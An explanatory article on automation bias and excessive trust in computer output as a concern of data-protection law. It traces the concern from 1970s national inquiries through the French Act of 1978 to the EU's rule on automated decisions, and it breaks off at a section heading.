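# Excessive trust in computers and automated decisions as a concern of data regulation

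## What does it mean to trust a computer too much?

Excessive trust in computers is the tendency of people and institutions to give a computer's output more weight than it deserves. It concerns data regulation because the harm usually falls on the person the output describes, not on those who trusted it. Official inquiries into computers and personal records identified the danger in the 1970s, France legislated against it in 1978, and European law has restricted wholly automated decisions since 1995. Engineers and psychologists encountered the same problem in cockpits and control rooms and developed their own terms for it.

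An imaginary case introduces most of that vocabulary. An official in a benefits office opens an application for housing support. Her screen shows a red flag beside the applicant's name, which marks him as ineligible for having income over the limit. Software produced the flag by matching his application against tax records. His file also holds three recent payslips and a letter from a former employer. She has about ten minutes to grant or refuse the support.

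### Trust, reliance and who decides

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. An official trusts a piece of software if she thinks well of it, and relies on it if she refuses an application because the software flagged it. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention becomes action only if circumstances allow. Trust therefore guides reliance but does not determine it. An official who thinks the software is poor may still follow it because the queue is long, or because overruling a flag means writing a memo to her supervisor.

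An experiment that Skitka reported to NASA in *Automation* shows how much people's stated trust in a computer can differ from their reliance on it. Eighty students performed a simulated flying task in which they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that prompted them. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could err and that the other instruments never did. On six occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it on an average of 3.92 of the six. Nearly a quarter followed it every time. Afterwards, the students estimated on average that about 82 per cent of the aid's instructions had been correct, when the true figure was 94. They had relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated its accuracy. The size of this gap may not carry over to an office,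 because the students had little at stake and gave their estimates after watching the aid fail. But the result is a good reason not to measure overreliance with a questionnaire about trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reach the same view in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice.

The flag on the official's screen is an example of decision support, which is computer output that a person should weigh before deciding. Other examples are a score, a recommendation or a draft letter. If the office had set the software to send refusals by itself, each refusal would be an automated decision, meaning a decision about a person that a computer produces. Such a decision is "solely automated" if no human had real influence on the outcome.

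In practice the boundary is harder to find than those definitions suggest. Suppose the official clicks "confirm" on every flag without opening the file. The office's procedures describe a human decision, and a person did click the button. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point to this situation, where an institution's rules assume a human decision but a machine directs it. The applicant lacks meaningful human involvement, which means review by a person who has the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome, and who uses them.

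### Four possible outcomes

The flag may be right or wrong, and the official may follow it or reject it.

| | Official follows the flag | Official rejects the flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Flag is right** | Appropriate reliance: she refuses a man who does not qualify | Underreliance: she pays a man who does not qualify |
| **Flag is wrong** | Overreliance, if the file or a reasonable check would have shown the mistake: she refuses a man who qualifies | Appropriate rejection: she pays a man who qualifies |

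Engineers have long considered overreliance on automation alongside the opposite failure, neglecting it. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called the first "misuse" and the second "disuse", and Lee and See give industrial examples of both. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take manual control as it crashed their Airbus A320. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

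Underreliance can do serious damage. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, which could lead to deaths, and *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes underreliance as understudied and potentially as harmful as overreliance. It can also be the more frequent error. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams played a question-answering game with two AI systems to consult. They failed to use correct help in 3.9 per cent of the cases where it could have saved them, and they abandoned a correct answer because of the AI in 1.7 per cent of the cases where they had one. When both systems gave the same wrong answer, however, teams abandoned a correct one more than 10 per cent of the time.

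Data regulation has nonetheless focused mostly on overreliance, and the benefits case suggests why. If the official rejects a correct flag, the public loses some money, but if she follows an incorrect one, a man who qualifies for help with his rent does not get it, and he had no say in buying the software. The European Union's AI Act has a similar emphasis. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the output, and it names no other psychological bias. Laux and Ruschemeier read this as a choice to tolerate some human error for the sake of human autonomy. They add that such errors can also violate somebody's rights, as when an overseer overrules a correct output.

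The table attaches a condition to overreliance, which matters because the usual experimental standard is too severe for judging officials. Experimenters commonly count any acceptance of a wrong output as overreliance, which is convenient in a laboratory, where they know the right answer. But if a tax record is mistaken and nothing in the file or otherwise available to the official contradicts it, she will follow a wrong flag however careful she is. The applicant has suffered an error, but the official has not over-relied on the computer. She would have over-relied if she had followed the flag despite payslips in his file showing an income below the limit.

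A person can agree with a computer without being influenced by it. The official might have misread the payslips and refused the application even with no flag on her screen. Some researchers therefore record people's decisions both before and after they see the advice, and look only at cases where the first decision differed from the advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had participants decide before seeing the advice. A benefits office that displays the flag at the top of the file has no record of a first decision, so nobody can say with confidence from one refusal whether the flag swayed the official. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that a single decision will rarely prove in court that automation bias influenced the outcome.

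*Reliance Drills* instead compares the advice with the answer the person would have reached alone. This seldom conflicts with comparing the advice with the truth when the decision is yes or no, but it can when the person is making an estimate. If the applicant earns 1,000 euros a month, the software estimates 1,100, and the official would have guessed 1,400 on her own, then by following the software she accepts a wrong figure that is still closer than her own guess. Overreliance in the sense that matters to the applicant depends on what the official could have found out, and here the payslips would have given her the exact sum.

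### Automation bias and the errors it produces

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. The official shows it when she reads the flag instead of the payslips, or when she reads the payslips, sees that they contradict the flag, and follows the flag anyway because it came from the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* emphasizes this discounting of contrary information in its definition. It also notes that automation bias leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that a system fails to flag.

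A commission error is acting on wrong advice. An official commits one when she refuses an application because a computer flagged it, even though the payslips show that the applicant qualifies.

An omission error occurs when someone misses a problem because the computer did not report it. Imagine that the office's software also alerts staff when an applicant may qualify for a disability supplement. A clerk scanned this applicant's medical certificate into the wrong folder, so no alert appears. The certificate is on the third page of his file, but the official, seeing no alert, never considers the supplement. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) observes that researchers often describe overreliance as a matter of commission errors. But a missing alert that the official takes as an all-clear has the same effect on the applicant as a wrong flag. Lee and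 See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

Skitka's experiment measured how much an aid can add to such oversights. The aid gave no prompt on six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students who worked without one, and so watched the gauges throughout, missed 0.18. The students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84. So an office could introduce software and make fewer mistakes in total, while its staff start making a kind of mistake they hardly ever made before.

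Complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. It is a habit, so it shows up more over many files than in one. If the office knows that one flag in ten is wrong, and the official opens one flagged file in fifty, she is complacent, even in a week when every flag happens to be correct. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Answering the telephone and dealing with people in the waiting room would compete for the official's attention in this way. Complacency makes commission and omission errors more likely. An official who checks every file but defers to the flag anyway is not complacent, although her applicants are no better off.

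All of these terms describe what people do with an output, so overreliance is distinct from faults in the software. Software can be inaccurate, producing many wrong flags, or biased, producing wrong or unfavourable flags more often for some groups than for others. An office with a poor system may still have no overreliance, because its staff catch the mistakes. Another office may have a system that is right 99 times in 100 but staff who have stopped checking, and the hundredth applicant is then refused even though his payslips would have shown that the flag was wrong. Better software makes such refusals rarer, but it does not make staff read the payslips. The word "bias" can cause confusion here. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is not a social bias like racial or gender bias, and that psychologists understand it mainly as a matter of where people direct their attention.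 The two can still compound each other. If the flags wrongly single out immigrants, an official who follows every flag passes the discrimination on. It is disputed whether overreliance also wrongs the applicant when the flag is correct.

### Why a law about records has a rule about decisions

Data-protection law governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. The main such law in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". That person is the data subject, here the applicant. The controller, here the benefits office, is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data and is legally responsible for the processing. The definition of personal data is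 broad. According to the European Commission's *Data protection explained*, it includes a home address, and also encrypted data if somebody could still use them to re-identify a person. The definition also looks fairly stable, since the member states want to keep it, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, although they agreed in October 2026 to negotiate other changes to the GDPR. Under the GDPR, according to Veale, Binns and Van Kleek (2018), in *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning*, data subjects have rights to see their data, to have them erased and to object to their use, while controllers need a legal ground for processing, must keep the data confidential and must assess risks. The law also covers profiling, the automated processing of data to evaluate or predict a person's traits or behaviour. Checking the applicant's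 income against a limit is hardly profiling, but scoring how likely he is to lie about his income would be.

Nearly all of these provisions govern who holds a record, on what ground and for how long. Data-protection law also includes a rule about decisions, though Veale and colleagues remark that the law "was not intended to significantly govern decision-making". They compare the GDPR to Frankenstein's monster, stitched together from earlier European laws and global principles. The rule belongs with the others because offices use records to make decisions about people. A benefits office's file on an applicant can be accurate, secure and lawfully obtained and still lead to a bad refusal if nobody considers what is in it. The inquiries of the 1970s had already recognised that a computer's reputation for being right could make this more likely. The rule that grew out of such concerns is now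 Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*. With some exceptions, it gives the data subject a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on him, as a refusal of housing support does. Whether the applicant can invoke the right depends on whether the decision was solely automated, and therefore on what the official did in her ten minutes.

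## Why did the inquiries of the 1970s worry about the computer's reputation?

If a benefits official refuses an applicant and he asks why, "the computer flagged you" is a convenient answer, because it sounds objective and he can hardly argue with it. A French government commission, the Commission informatique et libertés (1975), put the computer's reputation for never being wrong first in its list of risks to liberty. The commission is better known by the name of its general rapporteur, Bernard Tricot, a member of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Inquiries into the same technology in the United States, Canada, Sweden and Britain that decade worried mostly that organisations could learn a great deal about people, who could do little about it.

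The Tricot commission also grew out of a fear of surveillance. Early in 1974 the French press attacked the SAFARI project, which would have used a single identifying number for each person across all public files. The prime minister forbade government departments to link any more files without his permission, and asked the justice minister to set up a commission on computing and civil liberties. Its members looked for cases in which computers had already damaged liberties in France, but found few. For example, private agencies were warning employers about supposedly untrustworthy workers, but had not yet computerised their files. The commission's views on trust are therefore mainly a forecast, based more on argument than on documented cases.

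### The first risk on the French list

The commission worried about the computer's reputation for not making mistakes, though it thought the reputation had some basis. Computers seldom malfunction, and with suitable programming they can detect contradictions and implausible values in the data. But the results can be bad even when the computer works correctly. Data can be wrong and still look plausible. The reasoning behind a program can be logically consistent and false, and its conclusions can be slanted, or morally or legally objectionable. The commission wrote that the computer has "no capacity for astonishment" when faced with such things. For example, it would apply a rule that stopped a widow's allowance in the month of the funeral, even though a clerk might balk at doing so.

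The computer's reputation gives its results authority, and the commission added that the people who use the computer will generally have an interest in invoking that authority. This concern is broader than what psychologists later called automation bias. The students in Skitka's experiment followed a faulty aid even though their other instruments contradicted it, and they gained nothing by doing so. The commission's remark also applies to a bank manager who privately doubts a credit score but cites it to a customer because it ends the conversation. Teaching that manager to be more sceptical would not help the customer much, because the computer's reputation can harm a customer who cannot contest the result even if nobody at the bank trusts the computer.

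The second risk on the list was that computers sort people and situations into categories. Here the commission said that people should use the computer to inform and prepare a decision but should not let it take the decision, "except when that decision must be automatic anyway". Elsewhere it gave the payment of wages as an example of processing that applies precise rules to objective facts and leaves little to interpret. It also said that the person must actually exercise judgement before deciding, which an official who clicks "confirm" on every flag would not be doing. The commission wrote that relying entirely on a computer to assess human situations would be a *démission*, which means both resignation and abdication.

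The commission applied the same reasoning to statistics about groups. It feared that surveys were becoming so detailed that officials might form a "precise and convincing" but wrong picture of a person just from the group he belonged to. Health insurers were already analysing doctors' prescriptions to build profiles of their activity, and the commission could imagine similar profiles of courts and judges. A court whose judgments were often overturned might look bad in the figures when the higher courts had in fact changed their own case law, or when the court had tried out a reading of the law that would prevail later. The commission therefore asked that a human being always make a serious examination before anyone acted on statistics about human behaviour.

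Several of the commission's examples do not involve personal records. It imagined employees told by management that computer analysis had established that their plant must close, and residents of a valley that computers had identified as the best site for a dangerous factory. It asked whether these people would feel entirely free. The commission was describing a more general problem, in which only one side of an argument has a computer. Data-protection law as it later developed would do little for the employees or the residents, since it protects individuals whose data an organisation processes.

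### Disputing the "truths" that come out of computers

The commission returned to the subject in its last chapter, on computing and democracy. One section dealt with being able to dispute the "truths" that come out of computers. It started from the principle that using a computer must not reduce anyone's legal opportunities to know and challenge the data and processes behind a result used against them. If anything, computing should increase those opportunities.

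The commission wrote that a truth that comes out of a computer "must be capable of being proved". It said organisations should keep their data in accessible form, so that others could check whether a result rested on false, incomplete or slanted information, and compared this to the tax authorities' demand that businesses keep their accounts. It also wanted organisations to keep a record of their programs. Computer specialists objected that programs were numerous and constantly changing. The commission accepted the difficulty but held that losing track of the reasoning too early would be unacceptable where the consequences for people were appreciable.

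The commission's most detailed account of overtrust concerns models. By the mid-1970s planners were using computer models to study city transport, river basins, new towns and the world's energy supply. A team would gather data about the past, express the relations between the variables mathematically and program them into a computer. The model could then show the short-term and long-term consequences of a proposed decision within minutes or hours. The commission thought this method was better than any other at making people analyse a complicated situation precisely. It also listed the known criticisms: a model may omit important variables, projections are weak, and mathematical precision is illusory where nobody knows the causes well.

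The commission observed that in practice people often forget these criticisms. It explained that the specialists who build a model learn so much about its subject that their partners soon regard them as more competent than anyone else. The speed of the answers and the "luxury" of numerical detail also fascinate them. The official who is formally responsible usually cannot analyse the model, and has only common sense to set against a large display of apparently scientific means. Real power then passes from the official to the modellers. The commission called it an abuse of power if the modellers had shaped the program to favour certain outcomes without the official's knowledge.

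The official in this account defers because he cannot judge the model and the people who built it can. He need not be lazy or hurried. Because deference to experts is often sensible, this is harder to correct than a clerk's failure to open a file. If he has no means of checking the model, he does not over-rely on it in the strict sense, however badly it misleads him. The commission's remedies are mostly meant to give him, and the people his decision affects, some means of checking.

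It admitted that no French experience could guide it on models, and proposed three measures:

- Someone should warn decision-makers to treat such analysis as one tool among others and never to rely on its conclusions alone.
- The law should oblige those who build and run models to disclose, without restriction, the nature and source of their data and the reasoning behind their programs.
- Officials who use such techniques for decisions that affect liberties should have to declare it, and should be ready to answer questions from experts whom a new supervisory body would appoint.

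Other proposals had the same aim. The commission wanted the right of access to personal data to include the results a computer derives from them, so that a person could see his score as well as the facts that went into it. It said works councils should be told how computers would be used to manage staff, including how much would be automatic and how much would depend on human assessment case by case, and that employers should pay for a computer specialist to advise the councils. The commission also wanted to change how schools and universities taught computing. Manufacturers still trained a large share of the technicians, on their own machines, and nearly all courses were purely technical and presented computing as legally, morally and politically neutral. The commission wanted students to learn that a computer works from a model, and that the model is fully fair only if it can handle every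 case.

Most of these remedies make the output easier to challenge. Only the warning to decision-makers and the changes in teaching are aimed directly at making people less deferential, and the commission had no evidence that either would work.

### The American committee and the National Driver Register

*Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973) was the report of an advisory committee to the US Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare. The committee included data-processing executives, managers of social services, lawyers and two state legislators. It concluded that, with computers, an organisation's records could affect a person far more easily than the person could affect the records.

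The inquiries described a public that was far from believing computers infallible. *Latent Effects of Computer-Based Record Keeping*, the report's second chapter, describes customers who received wrong bills and unjustified demands for payment, and students who folded and mutilated punched cards until their colleges gave up automated registration. In more than one survey, about a third of respondents had voiced worries about computers and privacy. The committee thought it "no wonder" that people distrusted computerised records, and suggested that the loss of control and confidence might matter more than organisations' demand for information. It argued that people in a small town know one another's business but can identify anyone who behaves irresponsibly and hold him to account, which they cannot do with strangers who use a distant database.

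Widespread distrust does not refute the French worry, because the two concern different people. A driver may think the licensing office's computer is hopeless while the office acts on everything the computer prints. The committee's best example is a case like this.

The National Driver Register was a federal file of people whose driving licences a state had refused or withdrawn. Before it existed, if Missouri revoked John Doe's licence and he applied for a new one in Illinois without mentioning it, Illinois would have had to ask every other state about him. States therefore made such inquiries only in blatantly suspicious cases. With the Register, one query brought an answer within 24 hours. Most states then found it easier to put all their applications on magnetic tape and have the Register search for every name than to pick out the suspicious ones.

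The computer matched records loosely, producing about 5,000 possible matches a day, which manual screening cut to about 500 probable ones. The Register's operators estimated that three quarters of these were right. By that estimate, the Register confused 125 people a day with somebody else, or about 31,000 in a year of 250 working days. In theory a reply from the Register was only a "flag" that another state might hold a record on the applicant. But at least one state left it entirely to flagged applicants to prove that no such record existed.

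The three-quarters figure was the operators' own estimate. The committee did not report how many applications the states submitted in total, so the share of honest applicants wrongly flagged cannot be calculated from its figures. Nor did it count how many of the 125 lived in states that made them prove their innocence. The figures do show where checking took place. Staff at the Register threw out nine in ten of the computer's matches, so they were hardly deferring to it. But the state that shifted the burden of proof to the applicant could have asked the other state for its record. By leaving that work to the applicant, it treated a flag as conclusive even though one in four was wrong.

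By the definitions used here, a refusal based on a wrong flag would be overreliance, since a reasonable check was available. The committee instead used the Register to illustrate a "dragnet effect", in which cheap access to data leads organisations to screen everybody, and it called the result "occasional nuisance and potential injustice". It blamed cost and convenience, and its account does not depend on anyone at the licensing office having thought the computer infallible. Time magazine had earlier treated the Register as a matter of surveillance, "a step toward a computerized Big Brotherhood", but the 125 people suffered because the system failed to identify them correctly.

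Elsewhere the committee came closer to the French commission, with an example in which the record is accurate and the danger lies in how much weight someone gives it. It described a health-record system on an Indian reservation in the American Southwest, whose designers thought it an advantage that staff would know if a patient had once been treated for an emotional disorder. If such a patient came in saying he had scratched his wrist on a rusty nail, the committee hoped he would be as likely to go home with a bandage and a tetanus shot as to be committed as a potential suicide, but it asked whether he would be, and whether he should be. It also wondered whether people in other record systems could count on anyone as qualified as a doctor to make such a judgement.

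The two bodies used similar words about responsibility but drew different conclusions. The Americans noted that data-processing specialists tended to remain in control of computers, and that some would call this an "abdication" by managers. They feared that specialists would treat questions of social policy, such as whether to give everyone a universal identifying number, as questions of efficient technique. The French commission feared that a responsible official would accept a specialist's answer because he could not contest it.

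An appendix to the report, by the committee's consultant Daniel Lufkin, examines the design for a computer system to help run prisons. Lufkin imagined a coding error that wrongly marks a prisoner as homosexual. The system automatically removes him from a television repair course, which is closed to sexual offenders, and moves him to a more secure block because men with that profile are on average more aggressive. He becomes sullen, his behaviour triggers another transfer, and by then the record seems to fit him. Lufkin remarked that the prisoner would have exposed the error immediately if he had had a right to see his file.

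The same appendix shows how a demonstration could make a computer look more reliable than it was. When the designers presented the prison system to senior prison officials in Cincinnati, they ran part of the session from paper tape, on which they had punched the queries and the computer's answers beforehand. Someone released the answers to the printer with a foot-switch. The designers did this to avoid embarrassing failures, disclosed it in their report, and let the audience use the real system afterwards.

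The committee proposed the same remedy as Lufkin. Its code of fair information practice had five principles: no secret record systems, a right to find out what is in one's record, control over new uses of it, a right to correct it, and a duty on organisations to ensure that data are reliable for their intended use. These would have helped many people whose records were wrong, but none of them governs how much weight an official may give to a record or requires her to look at anything else. The American scheme relied on data subjects to catch errors. The French commission wanted them to have the right to do so, but it also asked for human judgement inside the office and for outside experts who could question a model.

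### Canada, Sweden and Britain

Canada's departments of communications and justice set up the task force that produced *L'ordinateur et la vie privée* (1972). Its members complained that the debate had so far relied on philosophy and anecdotes, so they surveyed actual practice. They found that about three quarters of the computerised files on individuals drew on manual files, which generally held the most sensitive information. According to the HEW committee's summary, they also found more inaccuracies than people generally realised, but few individuals who had suffered an intrusion on their privacy through computers. The task force framed its inquiry around privacy and related values, however, rather than around officials who might act on inaccurate files without checking them.

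The Canadians kept in close touch with an American study by Alan Westin and Michael Baker, *Databanks in a Free Society* (1972), for the National Academy of Sciences. Westin and Baker visited organisations that had computerised their records and concluded that computers had not yet created the new powers of surveillance that many commentators had predicted. This finding countered fears about data collection, but it did not settle whether officials trusted the data they had too much.

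Sweden's inquiry grew out of opposition to the 1969 census, in which the government was collecting much of the data in a form suited to computers. The resulting law took effect in July 1973. It required a licence from a new Data Inspectorate for any automated system containing personal data, and gave people the right to see their data free of charge and have mistakes corrected. The main provisions, as HEW summarised them, all concern the files and their uses, not how officials reach decisions.

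In Britain the Younger Committee of 1972 could consider only private organisations. It proposed ten safeguards, which the British Computer Society then adopted as a professional code. Nine deal with matters such as purpose, access, security and accuracy. The tenth, that care should be taken "in coding value judgments", comes nearest to the French concern. A manager's remark that a tenant seems unreliable is plainly an opinion, but once it is stored as a code among other codes, it looks like a fact to the next reader. In 1978 a second British committee, under Norman Lindop, recommended an independent data protection authority with binding codes of practice for different sectors. This too was mainly a scheme for governing how organisations handle data.

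### Weizenbaum's objection to correct machines

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a member of HEW's committee, made the strongest American statement about trust in computers, writing for himself rather than for the committee. In the mid-1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. It understood nothing, but people confided in it. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she used it, and some psychiatrists suggested that such programs might one day treat patients.

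In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that people ought not to give some tasks to computers, even if computers can do them. He distinguished deciding, which a machine can do by calculation, from choosing, which requires judgement and the experience of living a human life. His colleague John McCarthy had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and had answered "nothing". Weizenbaum replied that this was the wrong question, and that a computer might reach correct verdicts in some cases, but always on grounds that no human being should be willing to accept.

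Weizenbaum also gave an example of plain overtrust. During the secret bombing of Cambodia, American officials arranged for the Pentagon's computers to turn true reports of air strikes into false ones. Senior government officials with access to the secret output believed it, he said, because it came from the computer. This closely fits the French commission's first risk, because some people had an interest in the machine's authority and others deferred to it.

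Weizenbaum's main argument does not depend on computers making errors. The Tricot commission opposed leaving human situations to the computer partly because it thought there would always be nuances of feeling and morality that a machine could not grasp. Better machines could weaken that prediction, but Weizenbaum's objection would still hold. His objection also has a drawback that the commission's does not. If a program judged claims more accurately than tired officials do, refusing to use it would lead to more wrong refusals. Weizenbaum would then have to tell the people refused that the manner of the decision mattered more than its result, and many of them might disagree.

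### How French was the worry?

In an appendix on other countries, HEW's committee listed the themes that recurred across the industrial nations: loss of individuality, loss of control over information, the linking of data banks into dossiers, and "rigid decision making by powerful, centralized bureaucracies". Rigid decision making is close to overtrust but is a separate problem, because staff in a rigid bureaucracy may see that a result is wrong and still be unable to depart from the rules, whereas staff who defer to the computer no longer check the result. Concern about computers and decisions was therefore international, but only the French commission treated the computer's reputation for being right as a risk in itself and explained who stood to gain from it.

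French officials had connected computers with decision-making for some years. The title of a Conseil d'État study in its annual report for 1969–70 refers to the consequences of computing for public and private liberties "and for administrative decisions". The Tricot commission's membership may also have mattered. Eight of its twelve members were judges, advocates, law professors or members of the Conseil d'État, and people with that training are used to asking whether the other side has had a chance to answer the evidence. The German state of Hesse showed a related concern in its Data Protection Act of 1970, the first law of its kind. The Act required the state's data protection commissioner to watch whether computers shifted power between the branches of government, much as the French later worried about power passing from officials to modellers.

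Even in France, excessive trust in computers was one worry among several. The Commission informatique et libertés listed it first, but ended the list by naming heavier social control and greater inequality as the major threats. Its closing summary of proposals includes a right to criticise the models computers use to process data, but no ban on decisions made by computer alone. The French Act of 1978 introduced that ban.

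## How did the worry become a legal rule?

In August 1976, the year after the Tricot commission reported, the French government put a bill on computing and civil liberties before parliament. Its one-sentence second article barred courts and public authorities from basing any decision that involved an appraisal of human conduct solely on automated processing of information. The government had little to copy from abroad. Djeffal (2020) points out in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* that early German data-protection laws did not address the subject.

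### The French Act of 1978

Parliament made three changes to that sentence before the bill became the Act of 6 January 1978. It extended the rule to private decisions, including those of banks and employers. It made the rule for courts absolute by striking out the word "only". It also narrowed the rule from any automated processing to processing that gives "a definition of the profile or personality" of the person concerned.

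The final text appears in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977). The first sentence of article 2 barred a judge from basing a burglar's punishment on an automated profile that rated him likely to reoffend, even if she had other grounds. The second sentence allowed a bank, an employer or a benefits office to use such a profile, as long as it was not the only basis for the decision.

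Both sentences cover only decisions that appraise human conduct. Calculating wages by computer involves no such appraisal, so the Act did not restrict the kind of processing that the Tricot commission had thought harmless. The Act probably did not protect the imaginary housing applicant either, since comparing his income with a limit does not judge his conduct. If the office had scored him as a probable liar and refused him on that score alone, article 2 would have forbidden the refusal.

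Djeffal traces parliament's reasons to a 1977 report by Jacques Thyraud, the senator who examined the bill for the Senate's law committee. The legislators had noticed that Americans were discussing "crime coefficients" for offenders. They feared that decisions would lose their humane character, though they conceded that human decisions are fallible. They also feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", especially when a decision required interpreting the law. This is close to the *démission* that the Tricot commission had warned of. Like the commission, the legislators had few existing French systems in mind and were mostly describing a future they expected.

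Their fear of a flight from responsibility helps to explain why courts got a stricter rule. A judge signs every judgment and always has other material in the file, so she could satisfy a ban on sole reliance by mentioning any of it, however much the profile had swayed her. An absolute ban removes that temptation by keeping the profile out of her reasons, but it also stops her from relying on an accurate profile. Article 2 of the Act forbade judges to base a decision on a profile but not to read one, so a judge could still have let a profile sway her and given other reasons.

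Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing whose results are used against them. This put into law the Tricot commission's principle that people must be able to dispute the "truths" that come out of computers. It is much broader than article 2 because it doesn't require a profile or an appraisal of conduct, and it applies however much a human contributed to the decision. The housing applicant could have used it to ask which tax record the software had read and what limit it had applied, and to respond with his payslips, whether or not the official had already looked at them.

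He would still have had to discover that a computer result had led to the refusal, and then find the time and confidence to argue. The Act made arguing somewhat easier. When a person disputed the accuracy of data about him, article 36 put the burden of proof on the organisation that held the data, unless he had supplied them or agreed to their being supplied. At least one American state had instead put the burden on drivers whom the National Driver Register flagged. But article 36 covers only the accuracy of data, so it would not have required an official to justify giving far too much weight to a correct record.

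The Act also created an independent supervisory authority, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL). Public bodies generally needed its reasoned opinion before processing personal data, while private organisations usually only had to file a declaration. The CNIL took office in December 1978, and the Act came fully into force on 1 January 1980, according to the CNIL's *1er rapport annuel 1978-1980* (1980).

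### Seventeen years to a European rule

Few countries followed France. Convention 108, the first international treaty on data protection, had no rule on automated decisions when the Council of Europe opened it for signature in 1981. In *Minding the machine*, Bygrave (2000) names only two national laws besides France's that had such a rule before the European directive of 1995, a Portuguese law of 1991 and a Spanish law of 1992.

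The European Commission proposed the directive in September 1990 and amended its proposal in October 1992. The final text, Directive 95/46/EC, dates from October 1995, and article 15 is its rule on automated decisions. The wording changed at every stage:

| Text | Decisions covered | Forbidden basis | Exceptions in the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| French bill, 1976 | Court and administrative decisions that appraise conduct | Automated processing alone | None |
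| French Act, 1978 | Court, administrative and private decisions that appraise conduct | For courts, an automated profile at all; for others, an automated profile alone | None |
| Commission proposal, 1990 | Administrative and private decisions that assess conduct | An automated profile alone | None |
| Amended proposal, 1992 | Administrative and private decisions that adversely affect the person | An automated profile alone | Certain contracts; laws with safeguards |
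| Directive, 1995 | Decisions with legal or other significant effects on the person | Automated processing alone, where it evaluates "certain personal aspects" | Certain contracts; laws with safeguards |

The 1990 proposal closely followed the second sentence of article 2 of the French law. It included nothing like the first sentence, so the absolute rule for courts remained specific to France.

The European Parliament then proposed two amendments. One would have allowed automated decisions in some circumstances, including where the person had asked for the assessment or consented to it. The other would have given people a right to be informed of, and to challenge, "the information and arguments used" in automatic processing whose results went against them. This right was nearly identical to the one in article 3 of the French Act. When the Commission rewrote its article on automated decisions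 in 1992, it added exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. It rejected consent as an exception and left the right to challenge out of that article.

Article 12(a) of the Directive gives people a right to know the logic of automated processing of data about them, "at least in the case of" the decisions that article 15 covers. Member states could extend this right to other cases. In a state that did only the minimum, a person might have no right to learn how the computer had reached its result if a human had also handled the case. The French Act had made no such distinction.

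The safeguards for contracts also weakened between 1992 and 1995. The amended proposal required them to include arrangements that allowed the person to "defend his point of view". The final text gave such arrangements only as an example of a suitable measure, and replaced "defend" with "put". According to a commentary that Djeffal cites, the member states' governments had disagreed about whether to have a rule at all.

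### Two reasons for one rule

The Commission gave one reason for the rule in 1990 and another in 1992, and Bygrave quotes both. In 1990 it wrote that the rule protected a person's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to him. Powerful institutions held extensive profiles of individuals, and if they relied on a person's "data shadow" alone, he would lose any chance to influence their decisions.

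In 1992 the Commission warned that a result produced by sophisticated software had "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and that a human decision-maker might give it too much weight and so abdicate his responsibilities. This was the first risk on the Tricot commission's list, the authority that a computer's reputation lends to its results, and it now appeared in a European legislative document. Seventeen years after the French report, the Commission still expected the misuse of computers in decision-making to become a major problem "in future".

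These two reasons call for different rules. If the wrong is that a person was shut out of the decision, the institution can correct it by giving him a hearing, which it owes him even when the computer is correct. A rule against wholly automated decisions suits that purpose quite well. But when the wrong is a decision-maker's deference to the computer, a hearing helps only if she is willing to believe the applicant over the machine. The law would then have to change how she uses the output, for example by requiring her to look at other evidence before she acts on it.

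The Commission's examples show that it had something like this in mind in 1992. Data processing could aid a decision, it wrote, but "human judgement must have its place". An employer would break this principle by rejecting a job-seeker solely on the results of a computerised psychological evaluation, or by using such software to mark and rank applicants on a personality test alone.

The Commission objected to the ranking even though a ranked list is decision support, since somebody still has to read it and choose whom to invite. It considered "the strict application by the user" of the system's results unlawful. On that view, a manager who simply invites people in ranked order has not made the decision a human one.

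Under the Commission's approach, a lender could approve loans on an automatic risk score alone. If the score was negative, the lender had to protect the applicant's legitimate interests, for example by delaying a final answer until it had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. This arrangement has some merit because it directs human effort to the people whom a wrong score would hurt most. It also describes something for a person to do, which is to study the case. Article 15 mentions only the absence of automation and includes neither the phrase "flesh and blood" nor any equivalent duty to investigate.

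The rule did not cover a cash machine's refusal to pay out because a customer had exceeded his credit limit, since the refusal did not involve a profile of his personality. It also did not cover sending a commercial brochure to people a computer had selected, because in the Commission's view this did not affect them adversely.

### Bygrave's house of cards

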